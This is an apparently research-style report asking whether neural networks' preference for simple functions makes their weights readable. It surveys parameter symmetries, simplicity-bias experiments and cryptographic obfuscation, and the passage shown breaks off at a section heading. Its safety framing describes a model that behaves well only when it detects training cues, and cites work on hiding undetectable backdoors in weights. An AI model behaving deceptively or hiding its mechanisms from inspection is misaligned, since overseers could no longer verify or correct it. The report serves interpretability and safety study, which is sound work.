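# Simple functions and readable weights: does a preference for one produce the other?

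## What separates a network's function from the weights that implement it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical rule that turns one list of numbers (the pixels of a photograph, say, or an encoded sentence) into another. It consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, adds another number called its bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear rule. A common rule is the rectified linear unit, or relu, where relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Training changes only the weights, which here include the biases. A weight setting is an assignment of values to all the weights. For a large language model, it contains billions of numbers or more.

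Training sets the weights automatically. It starts with random weights and compares the network's outputs on a set of examples with the outputs its designers want. The size of the mismatch is the loss. Calculus then gives a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes, and repeats this many thousands of times.

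A trained network's function is the mapping from every possible input to an output, however the network computes it. The weights implement that function, and they also determine the hidden representation, which is the pattern of activity that an input produces in the layers between input and output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study a linear network with one hidden layer, where the hidden representation of an input x is x multiplied by the first weight matrix. Even in this simple network, the weights and the hidden representation can change continuously while the output stays exactly the same.

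Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave the link between inside and outside a name and a definition. Fix an architecture, that is, the plan of layers and units. Let Θ be the set of all its weight settings and F the set of functions it can express. The parameter-function map M takes each weight setting θ in Θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with those weights:

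M: Θ → F, θ ↦ f_θ

A network's weights determine its function, but many different weight settings can usually implement the same function. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) uses the term "fibre of f" for the set of all weight settings that the map M sends to the function f. Weight settings in the same fibre are equivalent.

Training determines both the function a network computes and which of the equivalent weight settings implements it. Most work on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to compute functions with short descriptions, is about the function, but whether a person could work out how the network computes it by inspecting the network depends on the weights.

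### The absolute value of x, written six ways

The function |x| is about as simple as a function with a kink can be. A network with one input, two hidden units and one output computes it exactly:

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x)

For x = 3 the units output 3 and 0; for x = −3 they output 0 and 3. The weights are easy to read. The incoming weights are 1 and −1, the biases are 0, and both output weights are 1. Each unit covers one half of the number line.

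Now change the weights and keep the function. The cheapest change is to swap the two units, which alters nothing except their order in the list. Rescaling is nearly as cheap: replace relu(x) by relu(4x)/4. This works because relu(αz) = α·relu(z) for every positive α, so whatever factor goes into a unit can come out again through its output weight. Any positive α will do, which means that this one trick already yields a continuous curve of equivalent weight settings. (A negative α fails, since it would switch the unit on for the wrong half of the line.)

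A network with more than two units can implement the same function in more ways. One unit can be split into two halves, relu(x)/2 + relu(x)/2. The coefficients need only add up to 1, so 7·relu(x) − 6·relu(x) also works. The network can also include a unit with zero output weight, such as 0·relu(3x + 1), whose incoming weights can be anything, or a cancelling pair, such as relu(5x − 2) − relu(5x − 2). Each member of that pair responds to every input above 0.4, and someone who studied it alone would see activity that tracks x closely, with no hint that the other member cancels its contribution.

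All of this can go into one network:

|x| = relu(4x)/8 + relu(x)/2 + relu(−x) + 0·relu(3x + 1) + relu(5x − 2) − relu(5x − 2)

At x = 1 the terms are 4/8, 1/2, 0, 0, 3 and −3, which sum to the correct value, 1. The hidden representation of that input is now (4, 1, 0, 4, 3, 3), whereas in the two-unit network it was (1, 0).

These are instances of general symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function the same. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) lists them for networks with one hidden layer: permutation, positive scaling, duplicate groups, and zero groups, which include the unused unit and the cancelling pair. The units in a group have identical incoming weights and biases, so their activity is identical and only the sum of their output weights affects the function. In a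 duplicate group, that sum equals the output weight of some original unit, which the group replaces. In a zero group, the sum is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the function.

A network with six hidden units can also hold the tidy two-unit version of |x|, with four units idle, so the tidy and messy versions are both available to gradient descent in the same architecture. This makes it fair to compare them, although *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) distinguishes equivalence between architectures from equivalence within one. Real networks have far more room to spare. Permutation alone gives a layer of 100 distinct units about 10^158 orderings. Current language models have their own versions of these symmetries. Most of them are transformers, and in a transformer's attention layers a query matrix and a key matrix enter the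 computation only through their product. Zhao and colleagues' survey explains that one can multiply the first by any invertible matrix and adjust the second to cancel the change.

Is the list complete? For some networks, yes. Zhao and colleagues report that when the nonlinear rule is tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, permutations and sign flips account for everything under known conditions. Relu networks are messier. Two-layer ones have no symmetries beyond permutation and positive scaling unless two units switch on at the same place, and the |x| network is precisely such an exception, since both of its units switch at zero. Given an extra unit and a bias on the output, one can also write

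|x| = 2·relu(x) − relu(x − 1) + relu(1 − x) − 1

which is correct for every x (at x = −3 it gives 0 − 0 + 4 − 1 = 3) although no unit in it looks like "the negative half". Theiss and colleagues include rewritings of this sort in their catalogue. They rest on the identity relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, which lets two opposed units build a straight line. For deeper networks, *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that in some architectures a share of weight settings greater than zero has no further symmetries, but leaves it open in general when permutation and scaling are the only ones.

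Comparing two networks weight by weight is therefore close to useless as a test of whether they do the same thing. Kutomanov (2026) starts from this point to develop a different kind of comparison in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*.

### Three grades of sameness

"Doing the same thing" is a loose phrase. In the strict sense, it means giving the same output on every input, as all the versions of |x| so far do.

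Two networks can also agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. Suppose all the training inputs lie between −5 and 5. Adding the unit relu(x − 5) to the two-unit network changes none of the training outputs, but at x = 10 the network now returns 15 instead of 10.

Equal accuracy is an even weaker kind of match. If the target is |x|, a network that computes |x| + 0.1 and one that computes |x| − 0.1 are both off by 0.1 on every input, so they have the same average error, but they never give the same answer.

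The survey by Zhao and colleagues classifies symmetries in much the same way. Some preserve the output on all inputs, some only on a given batch of data, and some preserve only an average over the data distribution. A symmetry that holds on all inputs also satisfies the two looser definitions, but the reverse is not true. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) searches for symmetries that hold on a given batch, where the change to the weights may depend on the data in that batch.

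The grades matter because they raise different worries. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways and therefore generalise differently, so standard testing cannot give assurance of safety. This worry applies to the looser grades, where the right test input (x = 10, in the example) would expose the difference. When two networks agree on all inputs, any difference between them is internal, and finding it requires looking at the weights or the hidden activity.

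Researchers sometimes use the word "function" in more than one sense without distinguishing them. In their smallest experiment, Valle Pérez and colleagues used networks with seven binary inputs. These have only 128 possible combinations, so a function is a complete table of the network's outputs. For a larger image classifier, they restricted the inputs to 1,000 pictures, and there "the same function" means the same labels on those pictures. Two networks that count as the same function in this sense could still label other pictures differently.

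### From simple functions to readable weights

In AI safety, the main reason to read a network's weights, and not just observe its outputs, is that outputs can mislead. A model might cooperate whenever subtle cues suggest that it is in training, and stop when the cues are missing. Someone who could read the mechanism from the weights might catch this in advance. They couldn't do so if the weights were obfuscated, meaning, roughly, that no feasible analysis would uncover how they compute the function.

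There is a tempting argument that ordinary training would not produce such weights:

1. Training prefers simple functions, in the sense that it ends at them far more often than at complicated ones that fit the data equally well.
2. Simple functions have readable implementations.
3. Training reaches those implementations.
4. **So** trained weights are not obfuscated.

This is a reconstruction. Pieces of it are in print, but nobody seems to have set out the whole.

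The first premise has the longest research record, which this report picks up with Valle Pérez and colleagues. A forum post, *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?*, suggested applying their finding to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. It treated the question as one about which solutions networks output.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a conjecture close to the second premise. Its "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" holds that humans can understand the algorithms inside networks that generalise. The strong version covers everything that matters in those algorithms, and the weak version covers most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, hopeless without some form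 of the principle, but they offer no argument that it is true. The principle is about the algorithms that networks actually learn, so it combines premises 2 and 3.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) come closest to the conclusion in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. They prove that someone could use cryptographic obfuscation to plant a backdoor, a change in behaviour on one secret input, that no efficient method would detect when that input arrives. They consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their construction, but they do not derive this from simplicity, and they call obfuscation in a more informal sense "much more plausible". Their remark therefore supports the conclusion only for cryptographic obfuscation.

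Premise 1 is about functions and is silent on weights. Premise 2 connects the two, but it is a claim of existence: somewhere among the equivalent weight settings for a simple function there is a readable one. For |x| this is plainly true, because the two-unit network is there on the page. Premise 3 is about weights alone. It concerns where in the fibre gradient descent stops, and nothing in the first two premises bears on that. Someone could accept both and still expect every trained network to look like the six-unit |x|, or a great deal worse. (The six-unit network is not obfuscated, to be fair. A patient reader can merge the units with proportional incoming weights, delete whatever has no effect, and recover the original. It is merely tangled.)

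Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's own. The explanation "one unit for the positive half, one for the negative half" is behaviourally faithful to every version of |x| above but explanatorily faithful only to the two-unit network, so a simple function guarantees only behavioural faithfulness.

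A little probability makes the gap exact. Computers store weights to finite precision, so there are finitely many weight settings, and one can write p(θ) for the chance that training ends at θ. If θ computes the function f, then

p(θ) = p(f) · p(θ | f)

The first factor, p(f), is the chance of ending at f by any route, and the second, p(θ | f), is the chance of ending at the weight setting θ given that the function is f. Simplicity bias is a claim about p(f). All weight settings that implement f share its description length, so description length alone cannot make one more likely than another. Premise 3 is a claim about p(θ | f), so it needs support from something that differs between equivalent weight settings, such as the sum of the squared weights.

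The standard explanation of simplicity bias makes the second factor, p(θ | f), harder to ignore. Valle Pérez and colleagues define p(f) as the total probability of all the weight settings that compute f, and argue that simple functions come up often because they occupy an enormous share of weight space. The functions that training is most likely to find therefore also have the most room for different implementations. To extend this argument from random weights to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent samples the weight settings with zero training error almost uniformly. If that held for individual weight settings, p(θ | f) would be flat, and premise 3 would depend on what fraction of the fibre, the set of weight settings that compute f, is readable.

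## What is the evidence that training prefers simple functions?

The evidence begins before any training. Fill a network with random weights and it computes some function or other. Do this a few million times and certain functions turn up again and again, while almost all of the possible ones never appear. In 2018 Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a bound which implies that the frequent ones must be simple. It covers input-output maps of many kinds, and Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to the parameter-function map:

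P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that a network with random, untrained weights computes f. K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the function's full table of outputs. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so experiments use a stand-in, such as a score based on how well the table compresses. The constants a and b depend on the architecture and the stand-in but are the same for every f. When a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper limit on P(f).

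### Why a frequent function has a short description

Suppose that a random draw of the weights produces f with probability 1/1,024. Someone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the random weights could in principle calculate the probability of every function, then design a code that gives more probable functions shorter codewords. The codeword for f would be about 10 bits long, because 2^10 = 1,024. That codeword and a description of the architecture together specify f completely, so K(f) cannot be much more than 10 bits plus the length of the description. Rearranging this gives the bound.

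The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability. A function with a very short program can still be rare, because random weights may hardly ever produce the operations that the program uses. Exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, is an extreme case. It is about as simple as a function gets, yet a perceptron (a network with no hidden layer) cannot compute it, so its probability there is 0, which is consistent with the bound. Dingle and colleagues also have a statistical result that the functions one actually draws tend to have probabilities near the upper limit. Exclusive-or doesn't contradict this result either, because a perceptron never draws it.

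The bound also has five conditions. The map must be simple, since otherwise b is so large that the bound rules nothing out. There must be many functions, and many more weight settings than functions. The map must be nonlinear. And it must not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which score as complex on any practical stand-in for K. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet all five conditions, although they call the last "perhaps the least understood".

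A bigger gap is that the bound would hold even if all functions were equally likely, so it does not establish any bias. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) point this out in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, and add that the rigorous proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when it is large. They then prove directly that such a bias exists in the perceptron. If a perceptron has n on/off inputs and no bias term, and its weights are drawn from any distribution that is symmetric around zero in each coordinate, the number of input patterns to which it answers 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1.

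With seven inputs, there are 128 possible counts of patterns answered 1, each with probability 1/128. Only one function never answers 1, so it has probability 1/128. A perceptron can compute seven functions that answer 1 to exactly one pattern, so they average 1/896 each. Far more functions answer 1 to about half the patterns, so their average probability is much lower. Nearly always giving the same answer is a crude idea of simplicity, but the perceptron's bias towards it is proven. The same team proved that extra relu layers strengthen this bias, at least in infinitely wide networks.

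### Counting functions in a small network

Valle Pérez and colleagues produced the first direct evidence for networks with hidden layers. Their network had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 relu units each, and one on/off output. Its answers to the 128 possible inputs form a string of zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew between ten million and ten billion random weight settings, depending on the run, and counted how often each string appeared. They scored each string's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is the number of new "words" a compression algorithm has to store as it reads the string, averaged over the two reading directions.

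Every frequent function had low complexity. The frequencies followed a law with no fitted parameters, in which the r-th most frequent function has probability 1/(r · ln 2^128). Under that law, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, compared with once in 3 × 10^38 if all functions were equally likely. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference.

This experiment is old and used a tiny network. Even ten billion draws reach only a very small fraction of the 2^128 functions, so the law is an extrapolation for the rest.

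### From random weights to trained ones

None of this evidence involves gradient descent. A network could in principle be trained without it, though very inefficiently, by drawing random weights repeatedly until the network gets every training example right. The functions found this way follow a Bayesian posterior, with the random network as the prior. If gradient descent finds the same functions with about the same frequencies, then whatever bias random networks have carries over to trained ones.

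In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of finding a network that fits the training data. One was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step. The other was to draw weights at random and keep only those that fit. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images from the MNIST dataset. They identified a function by its labels on 100 test images, so about 10^30 possible functions fit the training data. They trained the network with SGD a million times from different random starts. Drawing random weights until they fit 10,000 images is infeasible, so they instead took a million samples from a Gaussian process, a formula for how the outputs of an infinitely wide random network vary together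 across inputs.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two probabilities for each function typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close given that the average function has probability 10^−30. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The methods also agreed, though less closely, for other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for a recurrent network on film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the parameter-function map is the main source of the bias and that SGD adds second-order corrections.

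This agreement has been shown only for the functions that training finds often, because SGD's probabilities for the rest are too small to measure. In an earlier comparison of the same kind by Valle Pérez and colleagues, the agreement also depended on the assumed spread of the random weights. It was close with a wide spread and became significantly worse with a narrower one. They also found that the weights of networks trained with SGD had a variance about ten times smaller than their calculations assumed, which might mean that SGD favours better solutions than random sampling would.

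A third factor could still explain a correlation between simplicity and good generalisation, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked for a way to weaken the bias towards simple functions. The bias barely changes in relu networks, but in tanh networks it weakens as the initial random weights get larger. They built ten-layer tanh networks for the same 128-row tables, trained them on 64 rows and tested them on the other 64. When the target was simple, the networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse. These networks typically learned a function more complex than the target, while the strongly biased networks most often learned one simpler than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets.

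Even with the largest initial weights, which gave the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times likelier than average. That was not enough to prevent overfitting, because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. If the bias weakens to 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 120 are together 2^10 times likelier than those of complexity 20. "Training prefers simple functions" is therefore too loose a statement of premise 1, since a network can have a huge preference for simplicity and still overfit.

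Changing the initial weights also changes how training proceeds, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the prior's effect. But a calculation that used only the prior and the data predicted the complexity of the trained functions fairly well, so the prior's bias is the most likely explanation. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why networks generalise at all. They accept that SGD can add its own biases, and suspect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from these additional biases.

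### Architecture or gradient descent?

In 2023 Chiang and colleagues proposed what is now called the volume hypothesis, which says that among the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that do not. Gradient descent would then find networks that generalise well mostly because they are so common among the possible solutions. To test this, they drew weights at random until a network fit the training data, a method they called "guess and check". They used training sets small enough to make this possible, and reported that the guessed networks did about as well as trained ones. Other researchers doubt that gradient descent adds so little.

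Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that result to the trained networks' initial weights. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, guess and check reached 82.8% test accuracy and SGD reached 83.6% when it started from the large random weights that Chiang and colleagues had used. Large weights give large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network classifies every training example correctly. The gradients then vanish, and training stalls before it has moved the boundary between the two classes away from the examples. From standard, smaller initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check's accuracy did not change, because rescaling a layer of this relu network does not change which class it picks.

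Peleg and Hein also varied the network's width and depth. Extra width helped SGD but did almost nothing for guess and check, so they attribute that gain to SGD. Extra depth hurt guess and check and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged, so they attribute that effect to the architecture. Still, the 82.8% from guess and check is far above the 50% expected from a randomly chosen function that fits the 16 labels. Architecture alone accounts for most of the trained network's improvement over chance, and gradient descent accounts for the rest.

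Guess and check is impractical for training sets much larger than this. A function with random outputs fits 16 two-way labels once in 65,536 tries and 32 labels once in about four billion. Networks fit the labels more often, but the number of tries needed still grows exponentially with the number of labels. Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using methods from molecular dynamics to estimate the density of weight settings at each level of loss and accuracy. On larger training sets, they found the opposite of Peleg and Hein's result. In many models, the typical well-fitting weight setting generalised as well as SGD or better, although in one example this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

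Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, so they tested intermediate dataset sizes. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, which makes the number of weight settings finite, and estimated how many settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. Each visit to a combination raises its estimated count, and a higher estimate makes the walk less likely to return there. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the algorithm repeats the process with smaller increases. The longest run took 645 hours.

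The networks learned to sort images into ten classes. The base and deeper versions had about 76,000 weights, and the wider one had about 152,000. In the table, "random" is the most common test accuracy among weight settings with no training errors, and GD is gradient descent that uses the whole training set at each step. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing images. All figures are percentages, and those for GD and SGD are averages with spreads of 0.4 to 10.1 points.

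| Training images | Network | MNIST: random | MNIST: GD | MNIST: SGD | Fashion-MNIST: random | Fashion-MNIST: GD | Fashion-MNIST: SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
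| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Gradient descent leads random sampling by 21 to 30 points with 30 images, 8 to 17 points with 300, and 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture becomes the main factor as data accumulate.

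The first half of that claim is well supported, but the second is less certain. Between 300 and 600 images, the gap widens in four of the twelve comparisons, and gradient training is still more accurate in every one of them at 600. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100%, even if the ratio of their errors doesn't. On MNIST, random sampling in the base network makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient training when both use 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both use 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The table is therefore consistent with random sampling catching up on large datasets, but does not establish it. Networks with two-valued weights are also quite different from ordinary ones, as Pakman and colleagues acknowledge.

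Which account is correct hardly matters for premise 1, because on both accounts trained networks end up at functions that generalise. It matters more for the assumption that gradient descent samples almost uniformly from the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly, which is false on small datasets.

The studies in this dispute also measure test accuracy, whereas premise 1 is about simplicity. Pakman and colleagues themselves treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, and note that whether a solution "generalises well" depends on the test data as well as on the network. For MNIST, the link between accuracy and simplicity comes from the 2020 study by Mingard and colleagues, in which labellings with fewer errors also tended to be less complex.

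### Simple by what measure?

The length of the shortest program for a function depends on the programming language. A language could have a one-letter command for any chosen function, which would make that function simple. A standard theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other. The constant hardly matters for very long descriptions. But the functions in the Boolean experiments are tables of 128 bits, which never need a program much longer than 128 bits. A translator could easily be longer than that, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a function that is simple in one language is also simple in another.

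A less formal answer is to check whether the result holds under several measures. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested four besides Lempel-Ziv: the balance of zeros and ones in the table, the size of a minimised logical formula for the function, and two measures of how often a small change to the input flips the output. Frequent functions were simple by all of them. The measures correlate but sometimes disagree. The string 101010… is perfectly balanced, so the balance measure ranks it as maximally complex, while Lempel-Ziv ranks it as simple. When the researchers trained networks only on perfectly balanced targets, the error still rose with Lempel-Ziv complexity, so balance alone cannot explain the bias.

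Lempel-Ziv also has faults, since it depends on the order of the inputs and misses regularities like those in the digits of π. Networks even generalised on some targets with the maximum Lempel-Ziv score, which suggests that their bias follows some notion of simplicity that the measure only partly captures. Premise 1 still has content because measures defined without reference to networks roughly match what networks do. It would be nearly empty if "simple" just meant "frequent among random networks". This reply comes from the researchers who proposed the bias, and they leave open which measure best captures the regularities of real data.

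"Simple" can also describe what a network learns first. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited photographs so that the brightness of each pixel followed the pattern typical of another class, but a person could still recognise the picture. Image classifiers tended to assign the edited photographs to the other class between roughly the 16th and the 4,096th training step, but not later. Early in training, language models similarly relied on the frequencies of single words and word pairs. These results concern the order of learning, and the final function could still be complex.

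### What the experiments recorded

All of these experiments recorded outputs: tables of answers, labels on test images or, in the work on the volume hypothesis, mostly just accuracy. None of these researchers examined whether a person could read the weights of the networks they sampled or trained, and the Gaussian process has no individual weights to inspect. The two-unit and six-unit versions of |x| would have counted as the same result.

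## What does it mean for weights to be readable, tangled or obfuscated?

Judging the weights themselves takes a separate criterion. Weights are readable if

1. there is a short, faithful account of how they compute the function, and
2. someone can find that account, and confirm it, with feasible effort.

Here "faithful" means explanatorily faithful, so the intermediate steps must match too. In theory, "feasible" covers any method whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. In practice, it means a computation that somebody has the resources to run.

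The first condition fails when the function itself has no pattern. A network that has memorised a million coin flips needs an account about a million bits long, although nobody has hidden anything. A simple function cannot fail in this way, because its short description already covers all the outputs. (The route to those outputs might still be long and patternless.)

Simplicity gives no such help with the second condition. Take a network that outputs 1 for one long, random password and 0 for everything else. It stores only a hash of the password, a scrambled form that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The network hashes each input and compares the result with the stored hash. A patient reader could work out this procedure from the weights. But the complete account also names the password, and although that account fits on one line, no feasible study of the weights will produce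 it.

What is feasible also depends on the reader's methods. Suppose a network checks whether 110 on/off inputs meet 561 requirements, which encode the task of putting eleven pigeons into ten holes with no sharing. No input can meet them all, and a person who recognises the puzzle can see this quickly. An automatic checker can get stuck, because most programs that check such lists rely on a style of reasoning called resolution, and resolution needs proofs that grow exponentially with the number of pigeons, as Haken proved in 1985.

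Weights therefore range from readable to obfuscated according to how much effort they take to understand, with tangled weights in between. The six-unit |x| network is tangled but easy to tidy up, so it still meets both conditions. Other tangled networks may be far harder to analyse. Much deliberately garbled software also falls in between. *Obfuscation* (vitalik.eth.limo, 2026), a post on Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's blog, compares the old practice of shuffling a compiled program's logic to the Caesar cipher, and notes that people regularly break programs protected this way. Cryptographic obfuscation would have to withstand every feasible method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

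### The constant function 0, written twice

No function is simpler than the one that always outputs 0. Suppose a network has 10,000 on/off inputs, a hidden layer of 60,000 relu units, and one relu output. If every weight is 0, the network computes this function, and a reader can see that at a glance from the weights.

The same architecture can compute the same function by checking a list of 60,000 requirements, one per hidden unit. A typical requirement is "a is on, or b is on, or c is off". It fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and the unit relu(c − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. The output unit computes

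relu(1 − the sum of all the hidden units)

which is 1 if every requirement holds and 0 if any of them fails.

Now choose the requirements at random, with three different inputs in each and a coin flip to decide whether each input should be on or off. A given input meets one random requirement with probability 7/8, so the expected number of inputs that meet all of them is

2^10,000 × (7/8)^60,000 < 10^(−469)

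Almost certainly, then, no input meets the whole list, and the network always outputs 0. (This holds for on/off inputs. If every input were 0.5, the second network would output 1.)

The second network checks requirements that no input can meet together. That description is short and faithful, but hard to confirm. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that almost all random lists of such requirements need exponentially long resolution proofs. Other kinds of proof might be shorter, but nobody knows a feasible way to find one when the list has so few requirements per input variable.

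Testing doesn't settle it either, because a single exception among 2^10,000 inputs would make this a different function, and random tests would miss it. Someone who watched the coin flips can rely on the calculation above, but someone who has only the weights can't, because a designer might have built the list around one secret exception.

Logicians call such a list a 3-CNF formula, and it is satisfiable if some input meets every requirement. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Volkovich (2023), in *Mutual Empowerment between Circuit Obfuscation and Circuit Minimization*, note that deciding whether two 3-CNFs compute the same function is coNP-hard. This means that an efficient method that works for every pair would also solve a large class of problems that most complexity theorists consider infeasible.

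Still, that statement is about the worst case, and nobody has proved that random lists resist every method. Cryptographers use a stricter notion of hiding.

### The black box that cannot exist

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) defines an obfuscator as an efficient, randomised procedure that rewrites programs. The new program must compute the same function as the old one and must not be too much larger. The third condition, the ideal of a "virtual black box", is that anyone who can efficiently compute something from the new code could also efficiently compute it by only running the program on inputs of their choice.

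They prove that no procedure can do this for all programs. The heart of the proof is a pair of programs, C and D, that share two long random secrets, α and β:

- C outputs β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise.
- D takes a program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β.

Anyone who has the code of both can feed C to D and get 1. This works however thoroughly an obfuscator has garbled C, because D only needs to run it. Someone with sealed machines has no program to feed to D and no realistic chance of guessing α, so to them C looks just like a program that always outputs 0. Having the code therefore lets someone learn something they could not learn from the black box. The full proof merges C and D into one program, and also covers circuits whose inputs are too short to hold another circuit.

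The theorem also shows that some functions limit how opaque their implementations can be. Barak and colleagues construct a family of functions for which a reader can reconstruct the original source code from any efficient program that computes them, however it is written, in time roughly quadratic in the program's running time. Under widely believed assumptions, the family even includes functions that threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute. The gates of such a circuit compare a weighted sum with a threshold, much as the units of a neural network do.

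But these functions are exposed because Barak and colleagues designed them to reveal their secrets when someone runs them on their own code, not because they are simple. The paper describes the counterexample as "somewhat contrived". It is about as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient observer can tell from random ones.

### No more revealing than any equivalent

Since the black box is out of reach in general, Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. Let O be the obfuscator, and let C₁ and C₂ be any two circuits that compute the same function and have the same size k. For every efficient randomised algorithm A that tries to tell the results apart,

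|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ α(k)

Here α is a function (unrelated to the secret above) that shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every fixed c. In words, an analyst who sees one of the two obfuscated circuits can do practically no better than guess which original it came from.

The definition requires only that C₁ and C₂ have the same function and the same size, and it sets no condition on the function's complexity. An obfuscator of this kind has to work for the constant function 0 as well as for an encryption scheme, so a function's simplicity does not rule out an obfuscated encoding of it. All weight settings of one neural network architecture have the same number of weights, so they meet the size condition automatically. C₁ and C₂ can therefore be any two members of a fibre, such as the all-zero network and the one with 60,000 requirements, though the obfuscated version may need a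 larger architecture.

Goldwasser and Rothblum gave the idea a more intuitive form in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007). An obfuscation of a program is best possible if anything one can efficiently learn from it can also be efficiently learned from any other program with the same function and size. For efficient obfuscators, this definition is equivalent to indistinguishability obfuscation. The proof that indistinguishability implies best-possible obfuscation is short. If an analyst can learn something from O(P), the obfuscated version of P, then an analyst given an equivalent program P′ of the same size can learn it too. The analyst runs the obfuscator on P′ and applies the same analysis to the result, O(P′), which is indistinguishable from O(P). Barak and colleagues use nearly the same argument to show that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is as good as any other obfuscator,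 after allowing for the extra size of the other obfuscator's output.

Code that is "obfuscated" in this sense reveals no more than any equivalent of the same size, but it can still be easy to read. A construction that Barak and colleagues use to prove that inefficient obfuscators exist illustrates this. Given a circuit C, the obfuscator goes through all circuits in a fixed order and returns the first one with the same size and function as C. The output depends only on size and function, so the obfuscator is perfectly secure: nobody, even with unlimited time, can tell which equivalent circuit went in. Choosing uniformly at random among the equivalent circuits of that size would be just as secure. Yet for the constant function 0, if the list starts with the smallest weights, this obfuscator returns the all-zero network, which is as readable as a network can be.

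An obfuscator that outputs the first equivalent circuit is inefficient, because finding that circuit means deciding which circuits are equivalent. Impagliazzo and colleagues point out that if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, most of cryptography would collapse but obfuscators would still exist. The first equivalent circuit would then be easy to find, so these obfuscators would be no obstacle to readers, who could find it too.

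### Why an efficient obfuscator hides even a zero

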